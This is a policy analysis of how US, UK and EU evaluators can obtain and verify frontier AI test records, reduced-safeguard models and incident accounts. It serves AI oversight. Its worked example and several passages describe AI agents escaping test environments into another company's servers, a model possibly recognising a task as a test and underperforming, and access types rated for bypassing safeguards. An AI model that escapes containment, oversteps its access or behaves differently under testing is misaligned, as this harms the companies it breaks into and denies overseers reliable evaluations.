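A bipartisan group of senators also worked on a bill, in talks involving Democrat Amy Klobuchar and Republicans Ted Cruz and John Thune. Gold (2026), in *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill*, reported on 10 September that senators might introduce it the following week. According to Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, the draft would have imposed a duty of care on AI companies and let the government block unsafe models, but also overridden state AI laws.

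The override of state laws is one of the main obstacles to a deal. Cruz wants a single federal standard instead of what he calls a chaotic patchwork of state rules. On 16 September, campaign groups including Consumer Reports and Public Citizen asked the Senate to make independent evaluations compulsory and to let states keep the right to set stricter rules, in a letter published by Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026). A weak federal law that overrode state laws could result in less regulation than there is now.

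The Republican leadership has shown little urgency. On the day of the White House accord, House Speaker Mike Johnson promised "steady hands" but no legislation, according to Roll Call's *Congress continues back-seat role as AI execs feted at White House* (2026). After the accord, opponents of a bill could answer that the companies had already agreed to be audited.

### The state laws already passed

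California, New York and Illinois have gone ahead without Congress and passed laws built around transparency, safety frameworks and incident reports, according to *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), from the American Enterprise Institute (AEI), a think tank.

California's SB 53 has been in force since January 2026. It requires large developers to publish a framework explaining how they manage serious risks, report critical safety incidents within 15 days and comply with whistleblower protections. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. According to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026), developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue must publish a framework and report critical incidents within 72 hours, and can be fined up to $1 million for a first violation. The maximum fine is about 0.2% of annual revenue for the smallest companies covered.

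Illinois's SB 315 has similar rules from the start of 2027 and also requires an annual independent audit from 2028. It is the first state law to require one, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). Apart from this audit, none of the three laws requires an outsider to check a large developer's work.

None of these duties gives a state body the right to test a model. A California official who doubted an incident report could compare it with the company's published framework, but could not use SB 53's reporting rules to rerun the test that went wrong. California considered going further in 2024. SB 1047, which Governor Newsom vetoed, would have required outside audits and created a Board of Frontier Models to oversee development, according to a California Assembly committee analysis.

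The state laws may still help evaluators elsewhere. UK AISI or the US centre can read in a published framework which dangers a company says it tests for and what it has promised to do about them, then ask for the results behind a particular claim. New York's three-day deadline also means that an American authority may learn of an escaped agent before the developer has decided what to tell the public.

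## One request under three legal bases: what can be demanded and what can be checked

What an evaluator can obtain in December 2026 depends on the arrangements already in force, and a single example shows how much they differ.

Suppose an American developer plans to release a new model in three weeks. The developer has worked with the US centre and UK AISI before, sells earlier models in Europe, and used enough computation to train the new model that it falls in the EU's systemic-risk class. During one of the developer's own cybersecurity tests, the model left the test environment and got into another company's server. An evaluator now wants a reduced-safeguard version of the model, the developer's full internal test records, and an account of the test that went wrong.

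### Three weeks before release

The US centre can ask for all three but cannot require any of them. It has a good chance of getting the reduced-safeguard version, because NIST reports that developers frequently supply one. It is less certain to get the records and the account, since NIST's published descriptions of the agreements mention neither. If the developer refuses, or sends a two-page summary instead of the records, the centre can only ask again and note the gap in its findings. President Trump's June order adds little. It offers officials up to 30 days with a model before trusted partners receive it, but those partners may already have the model three weeks before a public launch.

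A deliberate lie is riskier for the developer than a refusal. Under section 1001 of title 18 of the U.S. Code, a person who knowingly makes a materially false statement to a federal agency, on a matter within its jurisdiction, can go to prison for up to five years. This applies even if the agency had no power to demand the statement. Prosecutors would find it harder to act against a company that left out its worst result, because concealment is normally an offense under this section only where the law already required disclosure.

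Other parts of the US government have stronger powers, but they could hardly use them in three weeks. The president could order a new survey under the Defense Production Act, but after President Biden's 2023 order the Commerce Department took almost three months to send its questionnaire. The Federal Trade Commission sent its demands to OpenAI and Anthropic more than two months after the companies disclosed the break-ins.

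UK AISI has no power to require any of the three items either, though it has asked developers for much of this package. It wants the version of the model that customers will get, a version trained only to be helpful, and the ability to switch safeguards on and off. It also wants the developer's test results to calibrate its own tests. It designs its tests and drafts its report before it receives a model, so it could spend most of the three weeks testing.

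If the developer refused UK AISI's request, ministers could name it publicly, which they have so far declined to do. If the developer gave a false answer, it would lose the institute's trust. A prosecutor might consider a fraud charge, but would have to prove that someone dishonestly intended to gain money or property, or to make someone else lose it.

The EU AI Office can back a formal request with a fine, but before release it has a weak claim to the version of a model with reduced safeguards. The AI Act exempts testing and development before a model reaches the market. Even if the developer objected on that ground and lost, the office would have to consult the European Artificial Intelligence Board, adopt a reasoned decision and give the developer time to comply, and the model would probably be released before then.

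The office's claim is stronger if the developer's European staff already use the model in their work. *Internal Deployment in the AI Act* (2025) argues that the Act can cover an AI system that a foreign company makes available to its own staff in the EU. It also notes that the Commission's guidelines list use for internal processes as one way of placing a model on the market. But it concludes that research and testing before such use arguably stay outside the Act. The outcome could depend on whether engineers in Dublin have been writing code with the model for a month or have only helped test it.

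The Commission has a stronger case for the test records. Under its guidelines, a provider's duties begin with pre-training, the first and usually largest stage of training, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of Guidelines for GPAI Models*. The guidelines do not bind a court, so the developer could still argue that the Act does not yet apply. But the Commission could set a ten-day deadline, and the developer would have to answer or risk a fine while it contested the point.

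Officials could seek an account of the failed test by asking about models already on sale. If the developer tests those models in the same environment, officials can't judge how it manages their risks without knowing how the new model escaped. A developer that had signed the code of practice would also have to give the office a safety report on the new model by its release, even without a formal request.

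| Question | US centre | UK AISI | EU AI Office |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whom does it cover? | Developers that have signed agreements | Developers that agree to a test | Providers with a model on the EU market; the Act's reach over an unreleased model is in dispute |
| What triggers a request? | A planned release | The institute's interest in the model | A need to assess compliance; for model access, inadequate documents or a systemic risk |
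| What may it ask for? | All three items, none by right | All three items, none by right | Reduced-safeguard version: weak claim. Records: arguable. Failed test: strong claim if it bears on a model already on sale |
| By when must the developer answer? | No published deadline | No published deadline | The date in the request |
| What follows a refusal, a partial answer or a false one? | No published penalty for the first two; a deliberate lie may be a crime | Loss of trust, possible public criticism | Where the Act applies, a fine of up to 3% of turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
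| What may it do with the result? | Advise the developer and work with other agencies | Advise the developer and ministers | Require changes; restrict or withdraw a model on the market |

### The same request after release

Once the model is on sale, all three evaluators can test the public version without permission. The US centre and UK AISI still need the developer's consent for the reduced-safeguard version, the records and the account, and they can no longer influence the launch.

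The EU's position is much stronger. The AI Office can require the records by a fixed date, including those of tests that the developer ran before release. If the office asks for transcripts and receives only scores, the Commission can fine the developer for an incomplete answer. It can also fine the developer for saying that tests ran without safeguards when the filters were on. The office can also demand the account of the failed test, because the new model's risk assessment should have covered that test.

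Officials could order access to the reduced-safeguard version after consulting the Board, on the grounds of either gaps in the records or a systemic risk. They would need to explain why they could not answer their question using the ordinary model. A developer that refused the order could be fined up to the same maximum.

Until August 2027, the office would also have trouble penalising gaps in the records of a model released before August 2025, because the European Commission's timetable gives providers of these older models extra time to comply.

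The legal route is not fast either. The AI Office was still assessing the replies from OpenAI and Anthropic more than three months after its first formal requests.

### Catching a false or selective answer

Suppose the developer provides records showing that the model solved 20 of 100 hacking tasks, and attributes the escape to one badly configured server. Both statements could be accurate but misleading.

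Evaluators can rerun the hacking test. If the model solves 28 out of 100 similar tasks, chance could explain the difference from the developer's result. If it solves 40, chance is a poor explanation, and the evaluators should ask what the developer did differently, starting with the number of attempts per task. A model that solves a task one time in ten will solve it at least once in ten independent attempts about 65% of the time. A developer that reports single attempts can therefore give a correct figure that understates what an attacker who keeps trying could do.

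To rerun the test, evaluators need skilled staff and the right version of the model, and preferably the developer's tasks and software. They need a legal power only if the developer refuses to provide the model, tasks or software. They should also use some tasks the developer has never seen, which is one reason UK AISI asks developers not to log its tests.

Evaluators need only skilled staff and a customer account to check some claims about a model on sale. Suppose that, according to the developer's records, a filter stops 99% of requests for help with a particular attack. Testers who send 300 such prompts would expect three to get through, but 30 do. Either the claim is false or the filter works much better on the developer's examples than on anyone else's. Testers cannot make this comparison for a reduced-safeguard version, which customers cannot use, and the developer might ban their account.

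Staff can also compare the records with one another. They should ask for a list of every run, including abandoned ones, with the date, the model version, the number of attempts and whether safeguards were on. If the list has 60 runs and the developer has sent files for 52, staff can ask for the other eight. A legal power helps them get the list from an unwilling developer, but it takes expertise to notice that the missing runs all used the strongest version of the model.

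#### Confirming that the tested model is the released one

A developer may still be training its model when testing starts. UK AISI has considered doing most of its testing on earlier "proxy" models, which would give it more time. It says that how similar a proxy must be to the final model is an open scientific question.

The most exact check uses a cryptographic hash, a short code calculated from a file that changes if any part of the file changes. Evaluators can calculate the hash of the weights on the test server and on a server that customers use. If the hashes match, the weights are the same. This requires access to the developer's infrastructure, and only the AI Office, of the three evaluators, can demand that access. If the developer calculates both hashes itself, the evaluators still have to trust what it reports.

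If the developer changed the weights to remove refusals, evaluators cannot use a hash to match the reduced-safeguard version to the public one. They then need access to both versions, and should check that the two perform about equally well on harmless tasks. Even when the weights match, evaluators still cannot tell whether the filters and instructions around the model are the same, and the developer can change those within hours.

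An easier method is to send the same prompts to the tested model and the public one and compare the replies. *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026), a paper from the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a British defence think tank, lists this kind of "behavioural fingerprinting" as a security risk because outsiders can use it to learn about a model. Evaluators can use it too, and once the model is on sale they need no legal power or special access to do so. However, it can miss a change that affects only rare prompts.

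#### Employees and outside experts

None of these methods would reveal that two other test agents had escaped the month before and that the developer had left them out of its account, but someone inside the company might. The AI Office's whistleblower channel is secure and confidential, according to 高 (2026), in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*, a report for the Chinese business outlet Yicai.

Whistleblowers depend on legal protection more than on technical access. California's AI law protects employees who make the disclosures it covers, but employees in other countries may have less protection. Officials who learn from a tip that a record exists still have to obtain it. The AI Office could name the record in a formal request, while UK AISI would have to ask the developer to share it, which might reveal that somebody had talked.

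Outside experts supply skills that a government lacks. They can use the developer's account and some technical documents to judge whether one badly configured server could explain the escape. To test that explanation, they would need the server's records or a copy of the test environment, so hiring them does not remove the need for access. Mätzler reports that the AI Office has appointed a lead scientific adviser to support model testing.

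### What limited access hides and what deeper access risks

Testers who can only send prompts can try a limited number, and their own assumptions influence which ones they choose. Hurel and colleagues also cite a 2024 argument by Stephen Casper and other researchers that testers who don't know a model's design may misidentify what caused an answer. For example, a list of final answers could look the same whether a model failed a hacking task because it lacked the skill, because its software tool broke, or because it recognised the task as a test.

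Deeper access can help testers tell these causes apart, but Hurel and colleagues note that there is no agreement on the minimum access an outside evaluator needs. The EU's code of practice provides for evaluators to have sufficient access but does not define what is sufficient.

Developers worry about what they expose. The RUSI paper grew out of three workshops in late 2025 and draws on 39 experts, including staff of AI companies. Its main product is a matrix that rates how far each type of access contributes to each security risk. "High" means that an attack would be significantly harder without that access. These are the ratings that bear most closely on the example:

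| Type of access | Theft of the model | Tampering with the model | Bypassing its safeguards | Accidental exposure | Access that continues after the test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompts and replies | Medium | Not rated | High | Low | Medium |
| Reading the model's internals | High | Not rated | Medium | High | Not rated |
| Changing the model's internals | Medium | High | High | Medium | High |
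| Test data and results | Not rated | Low | Medium | High | Not rated |

Hurel and colleagues conclude that every type of access carries some risk and that permission to change a model's internals carries the most. The matrix has no row for a reduced-safeguard version. A developer can offer one through an interface, so that testers never hold the weights. The risk of theft should then be closer to the first row of the table than to the second. But anyone who stole the testers' password could use a model that no longer refuses dangerous requests.

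The developer has good reason to worry about accidental exposure of the test records, because the risk is high and the records list known weaknesses. It could let officials read them on a secure system that blocks copying and automatically closes the officials' accounts when the work ends. These controls would slow the evaluators less than refusing access would.

The ratings show what can go wrong but don't measure how often it does. The paper describes them as indicative and some of the threats as hypothetical. Google funded the project. The paper covers private evaluators rather than regulators, so it does not rate the risk of a government holding several companies' model weights.

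### Information requests under the Digital Services Act

The Commission has used similar powers for longer under the Digital Services Act (DSA), whose duties have applied to the largest online platforms since August 2023. It opened proceedings against X within months, and later against TikTok, AliExpress and Meta. According to Christoph, none of these cases led to a fine in the first year, but they persuaded platforms that the Commission would use its powers.

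A request to TikTok brought quick results. In April 2024 the company launched an app in France and Spain that rewarded people for watching videos, without first sending the Commission a risk assessment that the DSA required. The Commission gave it 24 hours to produce the assessment. When TikTok missed the deadline, the Commission opened proceedings, threatened daily penalties and proposed to suspend the rewards. TikTok suspended them itself two days later, and in August it made a binding commitment to withdraw them from the EU permanently.

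The case against X took much longer. The Commission opened it in December 2023 and fined X €120 million in December 2025, the first fine under the DSA. The fine concerned X's paid blue ticks, its advertising archive and its failure to give researchers access to data. Officials could observe much of this from outside the company.

X's recommendation algorithm is a closer parallel to an AI model. In January 2025 the Commission demanded internal documents about the algorithm and access to some of X's technical interfaces, and ordered the company to preserve evidence. A year later it widened its investigation.

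Requests therefore seem to work best when the law already requires a particular document and officials can threaten action against the product itself. The AI Office could request an Article 55 risk assessment in the same way. The request for full test records looks more like the X case, because officials would have to work out what the records mean and what is missing from them.

The AI Act allows a larger fine for a misleading answer than the DSA does, up to 3% of worldwide turnover compared with 1%. But the daily penalties that the Commission threatened against TikTok do not appear to be available against AI model providers.

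### The staff to do the checking

Christoph notes that the DSA team had more staff than the AI Office and years of experience in competition cases. Stan reported that the AI Office's evaluation unit had 36 people in July 2026. Virkkunen's figure of more than 40 in the AI safety unit may cover much the same group. Most of them have technical backgrounds, particularly in cybersecurity, according to Agence Europe.

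The AI Office already has a lot of work. It must read the replies to the August requests and write new requests that will survive a challenge in court, and it now supervises many AI systems as well as models. UK AISI has no duty to build legal cases, and it seems to have more technical staff.

According to Christoph, the AI policy non-profit Pour Demain recommended that the office have at least 160 people supervising general-purpose models by 2030, not counting staff who do other work. Starting from a little over 40, the office would need to add about 30 people a year, on top of replacing anyone who leaves.

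The EU AI Office may have difficulty hiring. Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office* reported that at least two people had left the office for UK AISI. It also compared UK AISI's initial £100 million with the office's €46.5 million, and quoted UK AISI's chair, Ian Hogarth, on the advantages of working like a start-up inside government. Uuk (2026) reported in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* that by October 2026 the Commission faced criticism within the EU over the pace and resourcing of enforcement.

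Outside experts could do some of the testing, but few are qualified, and the office would still need its own specialists to instruct them and judge their work. With a small staff, the office might sensibly check a few important claims in depth and read most other answers only once.

### The case for voluntary access

Voluntary access is faster when the developer is willing. UK AISI began testing models four days after OpenAI admitted its part in the Hugging Face break-in, a month before the AI Office sent its first formal letters. This comparison slightly overstates the advantage of voluntary access, because the Commission had no enforcement powers for part of that time and was asking different questions. Even with a willing developer, evaluators may not have enough time, as the short test of Claude Sonnet 4.5 showed.

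The clearest advantage of voluntary agreements is early access to models. The US centre and UK AISI have repeatedly tested unreleased models, while the AI Office might spend the last three weeks before a launch arguing about whether the Act applies.

Trust matters most for the account of the failed test. Engineers may speculate freely with testers they know, and an early guess about the cause can save days of work. A formal answer is likely to be more cautious. The company remains fully responsible for errors even when its lawyers supply the information, so a lawyer will probably remove a guess that might be wrong.

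The European Commission's procedural regulation gives lawyers another reason to be careful. In proceedings for a fine, it treats a company that voluntarily supplied documents as having agreed that the accused provider's side may see them under the rules on access to the file. Business secrets have some protection, but outside advisers can usually read the full versions. A developer might hesitate to volunteer a frank description of its methods if a competitor's advisers could later read it.

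These claims are hard to test because outsiders cannot compare how frank companies were in their voluntary reports and in their answers to the Commission's formal requests. The public voluntary reports come mostly from companies that were pleased with the collaboration, and the answers to the formal requests are secret.

### The case for a statutory power

A law can bind companies that do not want to cooperate. UK AISI can test such a company's public models, but unlike the AI Office, it cannot require the company to provide the records. This difference matters because the companies most willing to invite testers may not be the ones whose models most need testing.

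A formal request should also, at least on paper, produce more complete records than voluntary disclosure. The documents that OpenAI and Anthropic had volunteered did not satisfy the AI Office, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026). With a formal request, officials can specify every record they want and penalise any omission they discover, but the request does not help them discover omissions.

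Statutes also tend to outlast governments. The Trump administration could renegotiate the US centre's agreements without a vote in Congress, and it could end Biden's reporting requirement because that rested on an executive order. The EU can change the AI Act, as it did in July 2026, but only through a public process in the Parliament and the Council. However, a government can keep a statute in place but leave its evaluators without staff.

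### Holding a legal power in reserve

Governments can combine the voluntary and statutory routes by asking first and using their legal powers only if the answer is inadequate, as the AI Act's structured dialogue allows. Companies have a reason to talk when officials could otherwise send a formal request, and officials can learn from the talks what to request. Some of the copyright requests of August 2026 followed this pattern, going to companies that had skipped the voluntary talks, according to TIC's en la Web's *Bruselas manda sus primeras cartas del AI Act* (2026).

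The Commission has also tried to combine threats with cooperation. On 11 September its spokesperson Thomas Regnier said it was "high time for these providers to get their house in order". He mentioned that the Commission could recall models, but added that it was in close contact with Anthropic and OpenAI. Cornelißen (2026), in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*, notes that the Commission had not previously publicly raised a recall over particular incidents. Both companies later answered its questions, so the threat did not end cooperation, though it may have made them more careful about what they wrote.

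A reserve power could do more harm if developers cannot predict when officials will use it. After the American restrictions on Anthropic in June 2026, another developer could conclude that cooperation offers little protection. The British system avoids this problem, but UK AISI could not make a stronger request when Anthropic withheld Claude Mythos 5.1 before release.

On balance, a reserve power probably helps, provided that officials explain when they will use it and don't treat every weakness a developer volunteers as grounds for a fine. In the example, they could ask informally for the reduced-safeguard version and the engineers' first thoughts about the failed test, then formally request a list of test runs and a final account. The developer would have some freedom to be wrong in the first conversation but would still have to sign the list and the account.
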